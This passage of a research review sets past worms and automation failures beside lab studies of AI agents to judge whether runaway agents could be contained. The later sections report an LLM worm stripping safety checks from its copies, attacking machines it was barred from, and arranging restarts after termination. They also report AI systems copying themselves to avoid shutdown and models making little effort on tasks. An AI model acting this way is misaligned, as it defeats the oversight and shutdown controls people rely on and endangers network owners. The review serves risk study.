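where s is the number of addresses it tries per second, N is the number of vulnerable machines, and 2³² (about 4.3 billion) is the number of possible addresses. Moore and colleagues estimated that the average copy tried about 4,000 addresses per second. With 75,000 vulnerable machines, K is about 0.07 per second, so the number of infections should double roughly every ten seconds. This is close to the measured value. As the infected share of vulnerable machines, a, rises, more attempts are wasted and growth slows:

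da/dt = K a (1 − a)

By the same formula, if owners had patched half of the vulnerable machines beforehand, K would have been half as large and the number of infections would have doubled about every 17 seconds. The patches would have protected that half, but would not have given anyone time to protect the rest.

The real outbreak followed this curve until the worm's own traffic slowed its spread. After about three minutes, its copies were trying more than 55 million addresses a second, and many networks could carry no more. New copies had to compete with old ones for the same connections. A program with any feedback might have slowed down, but Slammer continued at full speed. The congestion contributed to cancelled flights and failed cash machines.

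Within an hour, many network operators were blocking traffic to the port (a numbered channel for one kind of traffic) that Slammer used. The block was almost perfect, because every copy of the worm kept sending the same packet to that port and little else of importance used it. But the filters did nothing to limit the number of infections, since the worm had already reached nearly every machine it could infect. Moore, Paxson and colleagues conclude in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that the worm spread too fast for human response to be effective. They had argued in their first report that defences against worms like this would have to be automatic.

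### Blaster, 2003

Blaster began to spread in August 2003 through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched less than four weeks earlier. Its author had programmed it to start flooding windowsupdate.com with traffic on 16 August, apparently to stop people from downloading the patch. Unlike Code Red, Blaster stored its target's domain name and looked up the IP address, so it could have followed the site to a new address.

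Microsoft instead withdrew the name windowsupdate.com, which it could do without because the name only forwarded visitors to the real update site at a different address. Blaster had no alternative target, so the planned attack had almost no effect. As with the White House site, this protected the target but did not remove the worm from any infected machine. Blaster also made many computers restart every few minutes, which left their owners little time to download the patch.

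About a week after Blaster appeared, somebody released another worm, Welchia. It entered machines through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Its search for machines to repair produced so much traffic that it disrupted networks. Welchia resembles a reckless agent in that it did damage as a side effect of an arguably useful task, but it could not detect the damage or slow down.

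### WannaCry, 2017

WannaCry encrypted a computer's files and displayed a demand for payment to unlock them. On 12 May 2017 it spread to organisations worldwide, including many British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw two months earlier, but many machines didn't have it.

Each copy first tried to contact a web address made up of a long string of meaningless letters, and quit if it got an answer. Nobody owned the address until Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed it and registered it that afternoon for about eleven dollars. He routinely registered addresses he found in malware to count infected machines. He learned only later that registering this one had stopped the outbreak.

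Hutchins suggested that the author added the check to keep the program from being studied. Researchers often run malware on isolated test machines that answer any request, so an answer from a nonexistent address would suggest that the program was on one of them. If he was right, the check relied on a fixed prediction about defenders, that only their test machines would return an answer. Once the address existed, the prediction was wrong on every machine that could reach it, and the program had no way to revise it.

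Copies that couldn't reach the address, for instance because a company's network blocked direct web access, could still spread. Files already encrypted stayed encrypted. Within days other versions appeared with a different address or with the check disabled, but people had made these changes, as Conficker's creators had with their worm.

### Knight Capital, 2012

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of automated trading. A 2013 US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order against the firm traces the loss to an incomplete software update. Knight had new code for its order router, the system that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the market. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth.

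The eighth server still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a marker that had once switched Power Peg on, so any order with that marker activated Power Peg on that server. Power Peg originally kept a running count and sent small orders until the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the count to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again. Without the count, Power Peg received no feedback that an order was complete and kept sending more. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

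Knight's staff had received 97 automatic emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, the staff suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This restored the old behaviour, so incoming orders activated Power Peg there too and the losses grew faster. Nothing in the program prevented the operators from intervening, but they had misunderstood it. The damage ended when Knight stopped the router from sending orders.

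### Boeing's MCAS

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software on the 737 MAX, pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed that it was pointing too high relative to the airflow. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the sensor gave a false reading soon after take-off. Each time the pilots used a switch to bring the nose back up, MCAS waited a few seconds and pushed it down again. This happened more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The pilots' corrections only paused MCAS, which could not take account of what they were trying to do. The day before, a different crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely after cutting power to the motor that MCAS controlled. A second crash, in Ethiopia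 in March 2019, killed another 157 people, and regulators around the world then grounded the 737 MAX. Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and normally acts only once each time the nose rises too far.

### Why single fixes worked

Every copy of a fixed program behaves the same way, so defenders who understand one copy understand them all. The directory named "sh" blocked the Morris worm on every machine where somebody created it, and Hutchins's domain registration worked against WannaCry on several continents at once. Defenders didn't need to know how a program got in, as long as they could find a step it always took.

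The worms' built-in precautions also helped the defenders. If Spafford is right about the one copy in seven and Hutchins about the web address, both authors had tried to anticipate their opponents. But Morris's precaution overloaded machines and exposed the worm, and WannaCry's gave strangers a way to switch it off.

The fixes had different effects, though. The White House and Microsoft each protected a worm's target, but the worms remained on the infected machines. The filters against Slammer relieved the networks after machines were infected. Only the measures against the Morris worm and WannaCry prevented many new infections, and both worms had done considerable damage by then.

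Some of the most effective measures didn't depend on the program having a fixed repertoire. Eichin and Rochlis rate full isolation from the network as inconvenient but very effective and simple to carry out. The crew that cut the power to the motor, and the regulators who grounded the 737 MAX, did not rely on MCAS's behavior being fixed either. So the case reports support the claim that people succeeded because these programs could not adapt, but only for some of the measures that worked.

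In 1988, many sites shut down their mail when they heard that the worm was using it, including some that relayed messages for others. The shutdown delayed critical messages by up to twenty hours, while the worm could still enter through its other routes. Eichin and Rochlis call it a serious mistake, because information was the only real defence.

### Why nobody could correct the programs

The same fixedness also made these programs more harmful. Once the Morris worm was on other people's machines, nobody, including Morris, could send it a command to stop, because it had no code for acting on one. If it had, Morris might have ended the outbreak on the first night, when he regretted releasing it.

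At Knight and on the 737 MAX, people had control of the machine, but the program could not use what they knew. Anyone at Knight could have seen that 212 small orders did not call for millions of trades, but Power Peg had no count to compare them with. The Lion Air pilots repeatedly showed that they wanted the nose up. A system that could interpret their actions might have inferred that its sensor was wrong.

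An AI agent may be able to understand a correction, and in such cases the precedents would overstate the danger. But understanding a correction doesn't guarantee that the agent will obey it. These seven programs provide no evidence on that point, because none of them could understand a correction.

### Fame and luck

People write long post-mortems about famous incidents. Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* attributes the interest in the Morris worm to its being the first major network-wide attack on computers. A worm that infects a dozen machines and dies out, or a trading program that a clerk switches off after two seconds, usually leaves no public record. A collection of famous cases will therefore make the typical runaway program look more damaging than it is.

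The famous cases are also biased in the other direction, because a program becomes famous only if someone notices it and works out what it did. Experts told GAO that a slightly enhanced Morris worm could have gone undetected for weeks while it changed people's files. Moore and colleagues write that if Slammer had stopped sending after ten minutes, investigators would probably have needed hours or days just to identify the attack, and could never have identified many of the infected machines. Programs that stayed hidden are missing from the record, so the known cases may make defenders look more successful than they are.

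Luck affected how the known cases ended. Experts consulted by GAO said that with a few changes, the Morris worm could have erased files on every machine it entered. Slammer carried no destructive code and happened to use a port that operators could block with little disruption. If it had used the port for ordinary web traffic, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm. Hutchins stopped WannaCry by accident.

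Defenders also had bad luck. A mail fault kept Purdue's explanation of one of the Morris worm's attacks from leaving the university, and Bostic's second set of patches arrived corrupted. Without these problems, defenders might have ended the outbreak sooner, and the case would look like even stronger evidence that fixed programs are easy to stop.

Case reports also make it hard to separate causes. The officials and researchers who met in Baltimore a week after the Morris worm's release concluded that people had stopped it so quickly almost solely because Unix experts knew each other. Eichin and Rochlis observe that most machines on the network were never in danger, because the worm could run on only two types of computer. The worm's fixed repertoire is a third explanation. All three probably contributed, but nobody can rerun the outbreak without one of them to measure its effect.

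## Case reports of malware whose authors did the adapting

WannaCry could not rewrite itself, but people released altered versions of it within days. Some malware authors routinely watch what defenders do, write a new version and send it to the machines they already control. Each version is still a fixed program, so these cases belong in the "updates by an author" row of the graded scale.

### The 2002 forecast of updatable worms

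*How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) described a worm that its author could keep updating after release. Some worms of the time could already receive commands or updates, but only through a fixed channel. Goner took commands from a chat channel, and Sonic fetched updates from web pages. Defenders quickly countered these worms by tracking the chat channels and removing the web pages.

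The three researchers expected later authors to remove this weak point. In their design, each copy of the worm keeps a list of other copies it has met. The author signs a command with a secret key and sends it to any one copy. That copy checks the signature, passes the command to every copy on its list and then carries it out. Defenders can't cut the author off by closing one channel, and they can't issue their own commands without the key. In a simulation with a million machines, the average copy was linked to four others once the worm had infected 95% of its targets, and each later sweep of the network added two more links.

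A command could contain any code, including a new method of attack. An author who discovered another flaw could use a few thousand surviving copies to start a new outbreak, so cleaning most of the infected machines would not end the threat. The paper also warned that anyone who controlled a million machines could do enormous damage, enough to matter in a war between nations.

### Conficker, 2008–2009

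Conficker infected Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched about four weeks before the worm appeared. It linked them into a botnet, a network of infected machines controlled by one person or group, and waited for instructions. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review for the US Department of Homeland Security, drew on interviews with 15 of the people who worked to contain the worm. By then, nobody had identified the author or established whether there was more than one.

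The first version appeared on 21 November 2008. Each day it generated a list of 250 domain names (internet addresses such as example.com), which it tried to contact every three hours. The author could predict the list and needed to register only one name on it to send out an update. Researchers soon worked out how the program generated the list, but the author's encryption prevented them from taking over the botnet by registering a name.

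This version also depended on an outside website for a file that matched internet addresses to countries. When researchers shut off access to the file, the author built it into version B, released on 29 December. Version B also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords, and it disabled popular antivirus programs.

Defenders had tried once before to register a botnet's domains ahead of its owners. The security firm FireEye did so in late 2008 against Srizbi, a spam botnet, but ran short of money after about two weeks, and Srizbi's authors regained control. Against Conficker, the organisation that coordinates domain names waived its fees, and the Chinese authorities and the companies that manage endings such as .com and .org cooperated. The coalition, known as the Conficker Working Group, went public on 12 February 2009. By then it had registered every name on the worm's lists for the next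 ten days. Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the author's arrest.

Four days later, researchers found a version that could receive updates without contacting a domain. Version C followed within weeks. It would generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April, under more than 100 domain endings, most of them for individual countries. The defenders had less than three weeks to organise a response.

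The longer list had a cost for the author as well. Each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so a single name that the author managed to register would reach about 1% of the machines that day. If the author registered one name every day and each machine chose its 500 at random, the share of machines reached after n days would be

1 − 0.99ⁿ

or about 26% after 30 days. With the old list, one name could reach every machine that was online. The author had accepted slower contact in return for making the defenders' daily task 200 times as large. They now had to block all 50,000 names, because missing even one each day would have let the author reach a quarter of the botnet within a month.

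In March the coalition missed two or three names on the old list (the review gives both figures), and some machines, nearly a million in all, updated to version C. On 1 April the defenders blocked every name, and nothing happened. About a week later the author sent version E directly from one infected machine to another, much as Staniford and colleagues had foreseen. Some defenders had already suspected that the 50,000 names were a decoy to use up their time.

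Version E installed another group's malware, which sent spam and offered fake antivirus software for sale. Version E was programmed to remove itself on 3 May, which suggested that the author had rented out the botnet for a month. The review, completed in mid-2010, reported no later version and no other significant use of the botnet.

One year after Conficker's release, between five and thirteen million computers still carried version A or B. Members of the coalition described their efforts to clean infected machines in terms such as "absolute failure", but nearly all believed they had kept the author from controlling the botnet. They were judging their own work, though, and the review notes that the author didn't seem to have tried very hard. Some members thought a determined opponent would have found a gap in their defence.

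### Emotet, January to November 2021

Emotet appeared in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details. It spread mainly through email attachments. Its operators later sold access to infected computers to other criminals, including ransomware gangs, who encrypt a victim's files and demand payment. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues (2021), researchers at the security company Check Point, report that Emotet infected more than 1.5 million machines and caused an estimated $2.5 billion in damage.

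In the last week of January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of several hundred Emotet servers, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). They redirected infected machines to police servers. HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot* (2021) adds that German police then sent out a module that uninstalled Emotet on 25 April. The police sent it through the same channel the operators had used to update Emotet.

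On the evening of 14 November, analysts writing on the blog cyber.wtf (2021) saw machines infected with another botnet, TrickBot, trying to download a new version of Emotet. Somebody had compiled the file about 35 minutes earlier, and it used different encryption from older versions. G DATA (2021), a German security company, concluded that the police takedown had apparently destroyed the old Emotet network for good. Emotet's operators were building a new one on machines infected with TrickBot.

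TrickBot was available because it had survived its own takedown. In October 2020 a group of companies disabled 94% of its core servers, but its operators regrouped, and Ladutska and colleagues counted more than 140,000 victims over the following 11 months. Kimberly Goody, an analyst at the security firm Mandiant, had warned in January 2021 that Emotet's partners might help rebuild it, Computer Weekly later reported.

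The motive seems to have been commercial. Security Affairs' *The newer cybercrime triad* (2021) reports the security firm AdvIntel's finding that ransomware gangs had struggled to get access to victims without Emotet, and that one gang, Conti, persuaded a former operator to restart it. This is one company's account, but the demand was real enough for Emotet's activity to reach at least half its January level within weeks. The Hacker News (2022) reports that, according to AdvIntel, Conti had exclusive use of Emotet until the gang dissolved in June 2022, after which other ransomware groups began using it.

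### Why polymorphic code does not replan

Malware can also change without its author's help. Eurojust describes many botnets like Emotet as polymorphic, meaning that their code changes each time it runs. Many antivirus programs search for known code, so these changes make the malware harder to detect. A polymorphic program typically encrypts its main part and varies both the encryption and the short decryption routine, so its copies look different but do the same thing.

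*Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) reports that many antivirus makers were adopting "generic decryption" to catch encrypted viruses. The antivirus program runs a suspicious file inside a simulated computer until the file decrypts itself, then examines the exposed code. Metamorphic malware is harder to catch because it rewrites all of its code and leaves no constant part to expose, though the new code is still logically equivalent to the old.

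Neither kind of program makes a new plan when it is blocked. A polymorphic worm changes its appearance whether or not a defender has done anything, and what a scanner detected doesn't affect its next form. If the worm enters through a single flaw, a patch for that flaw stops every variant. Emotet also changed its code, but this didn't help when police seized its servers, and it came back only because people rebuilt it.

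### A closer precedent than fixed worms

Human-run malware is a closer precedent for AI agents than the Morris worm or Slammer, because when defenders blocked one route, the people running it switched to another. Conficker's author replaced the missing file, added a route that needed no domains and then lengthened the list of domains. The author also took account of what defenders were doing, and version B avoided domains linked to security researchers. Some members of the coalition worried that the author was reading their mailing list. If the author counts as part of the system, Conficker could replan, route around a patch and use a defender model.

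These cases only partly resemble a runaway AI agent. Researchers who took one copy of the malware apart could predict how the others would behave until the next release. They had analysed Conficker's version C by 8 March, and several members thought six months would have been far too late. AI agents on different machines might each find a different way around the same block, leaving defenders no single new version to study. Conficker and Emotet also needed a channel to their authors in order to adapt, whereas an agent can replan without one. But a runaway agent's developer will usually want it to stop, unlike Emotet's operators, who wanted their botnet back.

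Both cases suggest that adaptation more reliably helps malware survive than cause catastrophic damage. Conficker's author updated part of the botnet despite an unprecedented defence, and Emotet returned less than ten months after its takedown. Yet the only known use of Conficker's millions of machines was to distribute spam and fake antivirus software for a month. Staniford and colleagues were right about how such a worm could survive, but the enormous damage they feared did not occur.

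A machine can stay infected without remaining under anyone's control, so a lasting infection doesn't necessarily show that adaptation worked. After a year, Conficker still infected millions of machines, but they carried its two oldest versions, which the author had mostly failed to update. Version C was better adapted to the defenders' methods, yet it fell from over a million internet addresses in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December. Old infections often last because owners don't clean their computers. Staniford and colleagues found that Code Red, which nobody could update once it was running, was also still returning every month. Emotet is better evidence that adaptation helps, because its operators lost their whole network and built another.

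The harm was not always small. Ryuk, a ransomware program that Emotet and TrickBot helped to deliver, cost the American hospital company Universal Health Services $67 million. Emotet harmed many victims over several years. This suited people who made their money by selling access, because they needed their victims' computers, and the internet, to keep working. Conficker's use may therefore have been limited more because of what its author wanted than because of any limit on what adaptation can do. A reckless AI agent does not have a business that depends on keeping its victims' computers working.

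### Few, slow and afraid of arrest

One objection to the comparison is that human authors were few, slow and afraid of arrest, and AI agents need not be. If these limits kept the damage down, the restraint seen in the old cases gives little reason to expect the same from agents.

Skilled operators seem to have been scarce. AdvIntel found that other botnets largely failed to fill the gap Emotet left, and its revival depended on persuading a former operator to return.

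The authors also worked at human speed. Conficker's second version came more than five weeks after the first, although a later one appeared only four days after the coalition's announcement. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recorded several changes in Emotet's methods between November 2021 and January 2022, but no spam from 25 December to 11 January. The defenders were slow too, and many fought Conficker at night and at weekends alongside other jobs. They could keep up with an opponent who changed methods every few weeks. If the opponent had changed methods every hour, they could not have negotiated with more than 100 national registries each time, although disconnecting infected machines would still have worked.

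Fear of arrest is harder to establish. Conficker's first version checked for a Ukrainian keyboard, which led some analysts to suspect that the author wanted to avoid breaking local law. The Rendon Group says publicity may have scared the author off, but also reports that most cybercriminals feel they can act with relative impunity. During the Emotet takedown, Ukrainian police raided a home and identified two participants, according to OCCRP's *Europol* (2021), while HKCERT says the operation led to two arrests. Emotet returned despite the operation. TrickBot appeared in 2016 as the successor to Dyre, whose operators Russian authorities had arrested.

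## Laboratory experiments on AI-driven worms and agents

Conficker's author took more than five weeks to release the worm's second version. In an experiment published in June 2026, Guan and colleagues had a language model do the author's work, devising an attack for each machine as the worm spread. They tested whether a model small enough to run on captured hardware could break into unfamiliar machines and copy itself onto them without human help. In several earlier evaluations, researchers had judged models of this size too weak to be a serious threat.

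### The experiment by Guan and colleagues

The test network had 33 virtual machines (computers simulated in software) on isolated servers. Some ran Linux or Windows, and others imitated small devices such as a printer and a camera. The researchers planted at least one weakness in each machine. Some weaknesses were published software flaws, including the one WannaCry exploited. Others were common mistakes, such as a default password or a missing access check, and the details of these mistakes differ from machine to machine.

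The model, released in 2025, is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it. It fits on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory. The researchers didn't retrain it, but they added software called a harness, which kept notes, supplied relevant background information and handled routine jobs that the model tended to get wrong.

Each of the 15 runs began with one copy of the worm and lasted seven days. On average, the worm identified the weakness in 31.3 of the network's 33 machines, gained full control of 23.1 and started a working copy of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. Those copies attacked further machines, and the longest chains reached seven generations. The paper also reports that the worm took over 73.8% of the network, and TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* repeats this figure, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%.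 The higher figure matches 23.1 out of 31.3, which is the share taken over of the machines whose weakness the worm had identified.

Three of the machines had weaknesses that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. The worm gained full control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts. The researchers had supplied public documents about the weaknesses for the harness to retrieve, so the worm didn't discover them itself. For two of the three machines, a single document with instructions was enough. Even so, a worm with a fixed repertoire could not have used these documents to attack the machines.

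### What the worm did after a failed attempt

The worm succeeded in 44% of its attempts to take over a machine. In about two-thirds of the failures, it had chosen the right weakness and a suitable technique but made a mistake carrying out the attack, such as a syntax error. In another quarter, it was looking for the right kind of weakness but couldn't find exactly where it was.

The worm's success rate varied widely between machines. It compromised one machine in all 15 attempts, but another, which had the flaw behind the 2017 Equifax data breach, in only 1 of 54. On the machine with the flaw that WannaCry exploited, it succeeded in 8 of 30 attempts. WannaCry carried finished code for exploiting that flaw, so it didn't have to write an attack each time and risk getting it wrong.

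During development, Guan and colleagues found that the model also kept pursuing approaches that could not work, so they wrote rules to stop it. One part of the harness compared each new plan with the record of earlier attempts and removed anything that had already failed. Another counted consecutive failures and, after enough of them, made the model consider a different weakness. If the worm used up its allotted steps on a machine, it moved on to another target. The worm did replan, since the model composed each new attack, but a fixed rule often triggered the replanning.

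Other copies of the worm could also attack the same machine later. The model's choices vary from run to run, so a second copy might succeed where the first had failed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 44%, three attempts give an 82% chance of success. On the machine that was compromised once in 54 attempts, ten attempts would give about 17%. The real attempts weren't independent, because copies shared the passwords they found and a failed attack could leave its target unresponsive. Still, the formula shows how a worm that fails more than half the time can capture most of a network if it can keep trying without penalty. On a defended network, each failed attempt would give someone another chance to notice the worm.

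The worm also got past some obstacles that the researchers had not intended as part of the test. They had added a safety check to prevent it from running outside the laboratory, but the check malfunctioned on two operating systems and shut down new copies there. Several times, the parent copy read the error message, found the check in the new copy's code, removed it and launched the copy successfully. At other times, the worm took its next target off a list of machines it was not allowed to attack, before the list could block the attack. The main containment was outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not reach it, and it held.

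In these episodes, the experiment came closest to routing around a patch. The worm disregarded limits that got in the way of its task, although it was not a reckless agent in the usual sense, since that task was to break into computers. In two runs it also arranged for a copy to restart automatically after termination, although nobody had asked it to. An administrator would see that as resistance to shutdown. According to the researchers, the worm inferred this step from its general objective of keeping a copy running.

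### A network without defenders

No antivirus or intrusion-detection software protected the test network, and every machine could reach every other. The researchers also left out features that would have helped the worm hide. They did not patch machines during a run to see whether the worm could find another way in. The experiment therefore tested the worm's replanning only against fixed obstacles, not against defenders who responded to it.

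The researchers intervened in one run, after they had mistakenly packaged a file of administrator passwords with the worm. Its copies shared the passwords and spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers tried to stop every copy but missed one, which still had the passwords and spread through the network again. They excluded this run from their results. A fixed program with the same passwords could also have spread again, so the second outbreak is better evidence of the danger of an incomplete clean-up than of the worm's adaptability.

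Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, told Page that the worm was "at best a lab-based proof of concept in a target-rich test environment". He added that even basic monitoring could pick up some of its scanning and repeated attempts. Trevor Horwitz, head of security at TrustNet, told TechTarget that real networks are messy, with old systems and inconsistent settings that make it harder for the worm to spread. But these conditions also leave openings. Mike Wilkes, head of security at Aikido Security, told TechTarget that large companies tend to be weak in the very areas this worm exploits.

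The experts also disagreed about patching. Tom Vazdar of the Open Institute of Technology told Page that if defenders patch one hole, the worm finds another. Bob Hutchins of Lipscomb University (not the Marcus Hutchins who stopped WannaCry) said that prompt patching and strong passwords are still good defences. The experiment didn't test Vazdar's claim, and it gives no reason to think that the worm could enter a machine with no known weakness. But patching alone would not keep this worm out, as an organisation would also have to fix its default passwords and careless settings.

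Guan and colleagues accept that their test was artificial, but argue that its limits apply to the prototype and not to this kind of threat. A criminal could use the same model to hide the worm's activity, and better models should make fewer coding errors. The researchers also stress that no AI company could switch such a worm off, but their evidence that it could run entirely on captured machines is incomplete, because they showed each part of a self-sustaining worm without running a complete one. In the main runs, the model ran on a shared pool of the researchers' GPUs. They tested separately whether the worm could install the model on a new machine, after giving it the administrator's password. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts, compared with 30 of 32 when the new copy could rely on a model running elsewhere.

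### Why the worm was slower than Slammer

The AI worm took about five days to reach half of its 33-machine network, or about one new machine every seven hours. Slammer infected an average of more than 100 machines a second during its first ten minutes. Reaching half the network from one machine takes about four doublings, so the AI worm averaged roughly 30 hours per doubling, more than 12,000 times slower than Slammer's initial 8.5 seconds. This comparison is rough because the AI worm's growth was closer to linear than exponential. It also favors the AI worm, because every machine on its network was vulnerable, while Slammer had to search the whole internet for vulnerable machines.

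Slammer's copies only had to repeat one finished attack, whereas the AI worm had to work out an attack for every target. It used hundreds of calls to the model for each machine, and many of those calls depended on the result of an earlier one. Each call is itself slow, because a language model writes its answer one small piece of text at a time and has to run a very large calculation for each piece. The average time for one copy to capture a machine is roughly

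T = n × t / p

where n is the number of calls per attempt, t is the time per call, including any command it leads to, and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose that an attempt takes 300 calls of ten seconds each. With p at 44%, T is about 6,800 seconds, or just under two hours. If calls were a hundred times faster, T would fall to about 68 seconds. At the start of its outbreak, each copy of Slammer found a new victim roughly every 14 seconds.

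Reasoning also requires scarce hardware. Each GPU in the researchers' pool could handle only about three to six requests at once, so a worm with many copies would have to capture more GPUs or make its copies wait. The Slammer worm, by contrast, could make full use of any machine it infected.

Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the slow pace gives defenders more time, but they expect this advantage to shrink as models and hardware improve. Five days would have been more than enough in 1988, when most sites removed the Morris worm within two. But a worm doesn't have to reason about every machine from scratch, as the run with the leaked passwords showed. An attacker could use a model to find one widespread weakness and then write a small, fast program to exploit it. That program could spread like Slammer, but it could use only the attacks written into it.

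### The Fudan University replication studies

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had already studied replication without the break-in. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) reported that AI systems built on two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, could make running copies of themselves. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, extended the test to 32 models with ten trials each. Eleven models succeeded at least once, and the best two each succeeded in seven trials. A model small enough to run on a good personal computer succeeded in three trials.

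The "no human intervention" in the paper's title applies only after each trial starts. The researchers told the system to replicate itself and gave it the address and login details for a second machine, which already had basic software. The system also had access to its own files. It had to work out how those files fitted together, copy them across, install missing software (the researchers had deliberately left some items off the list) and start the new copy. A trial counted as a success if the copy was running and answered a greeting.

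The obstacles were therefore technical faults rather than active defences. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) combined hacking and self-replication in one experiment a month before Guan and colleagues published theirs. It also notes that the 70% success rate was achieved with direct access to the target.

Within those limits, the systems adapted. In one successful trial, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B began with a vague three-step plan and added detail as it explored its own files, finishing after 32 rounds of planning and action. In a very small example of recklessness, some systems killed other processes that were in their way.

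Pan and colleagues also report cases in which a system avoided shutdown, but they had instructed it to avoid being terminated. Those cases are therefore evidence that it could avoid shutdown, not that it would choose to without being told. In another scenario, which is harder to dismiss, a system working on an unrelated task learned that people intended to shut it down and copied itself to another machine without explicit instructions. They report that this happened in some trials, which shows that it is possible but not that it is common.

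These results conflicted with tests by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had found that their models could complete only a few of the steps needed for replication. Pan and colleagues suspect that those tests failed to bring out what the models could do, and Guan and colleagues likewise think that the harness often matters more than the model. RepliBench, a set of tests by Black and colleagues (2025), also found that models fell short of autonomous replication. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates autonomous replication "weakly plausible" on the Fudan evidence and "weakly implausible" on RepliBench's. It notes that neither study shows replication continuing through a realistic series of obstacles, such as having to acquire resources and evade detection. The two findings are easier to reconcile than the ratings suggest, because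 a system that can copy itself to a machine it has been given may still be unable to get one for itself.

### Models that don't use their full abilities

A capable agent may still make little effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its abilities and resources to achieve the goal it has been given. They measure it as

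GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 centimetres. The model measures blocks well enough to reach 19, but its towers average only 17. Its goal-directedness is 0.5, because it achieves 2 of the 4 centimetres it could have gained over random choice. A model with poor measuring skills could still score 1 if it did as well as those skills allowed.

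The researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They first measured each model's abilities separately, then used the results to simulate how well it should do on a larger task. The block measurements were deliberately imprecise, so a careful model would repeat them. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then went ahead without them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap.

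In one test of how models respond to a setback, the model had to stack 15 blocks, but the tower collapsed at a certain height. The model could then stop or start again. Apart from the Gemini models, those that scored higher for goal-directedness tended to rebuild more. This tests persistence more than replanning, because the model could repeat its original plan. In another task, each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash handled the disruption about as well as their separate abilities predicted.

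An agent with low goal-directedness might give up when a defender blocks it, which would make it easier to contain than older worms. But the same lack of effort could make it more reckless. A model that skips measurements it has identified as necessary might delete a folder without checking who owns it.

The evidence comes from a world of at most 15 blocks, and the researchers had to leave out reasoning models because they often invented the environment's responses. The researchers measured only effort towards the goal in the instructions, so a model that had learned in training to finish quickly might appear to be making little effort while pursuing that other goal very well.

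### Inconsistent failures

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. An agent that deletes the same wrong folder every time has a high bias, while one that deletes a different folder each time has a high variance. The researchers call the share of the error due to variance "error-incoherence":

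error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

For a software test that an agent passes with probability q, the total error is 1 − q, the squared bias is (1 − q)² and the variance is q(1 − q), so the error-incoherence is q. An agent that always fails scores 0, and one that passes nine times out of ten scores 0.9. A high score therefore means that an agent's failures are inconsistent, not that they are frequent.

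The models answered science and general-knowledge questions, repaired real software and responded to questions about AI safety. The more they reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Harder tasks usually take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were more incoherent, although they were about as successful. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in most cases, but this effect was much smaller than the increase seen in longer attempts.

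Hägele and colleagues predict that future AI will sometimes cause "industrial accidents (due to unpredictable misbehavior)" but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If they are right, a runaway agent may stray from its goal before it gets past many defenders, and faulty controllers would be a reasonable precedent for it.

However, their tasks had clear right answers, and they believe training had not rewarded the models for the wrong thing. They warn that bias could come to dominate where training does reward the wrong thing. An agent that has learned to finish tasks no matter what might disregard limits in much the same way every time.

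An attacker's inconsistency doesn't protect a network if the attacker can keep trying. Guan and colleagues' worm benefited from variation between its copies, because one success was enough to capture a machine. For a company running a single agent, variation is a risk, because one bad action can cause lasting damage. Hägele and colleagues showed with a multiple-choice test that averaging several answers reduces variance, but an agent can't average irreversible actions such as deleting a folder.

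### Whether newer models adapt better

These studies used models released in 2025 or earlier, and several made comparisons that give some idea of the trend.

| Study | Models tested | Differences between models |
|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | One unnamed open-weight model from 2025 | No comparison |
| Pan and colleagues | 32 open-weight models released between May 2024 and January 2025 | Newer and larger models in the same family generally completed more of the steps |
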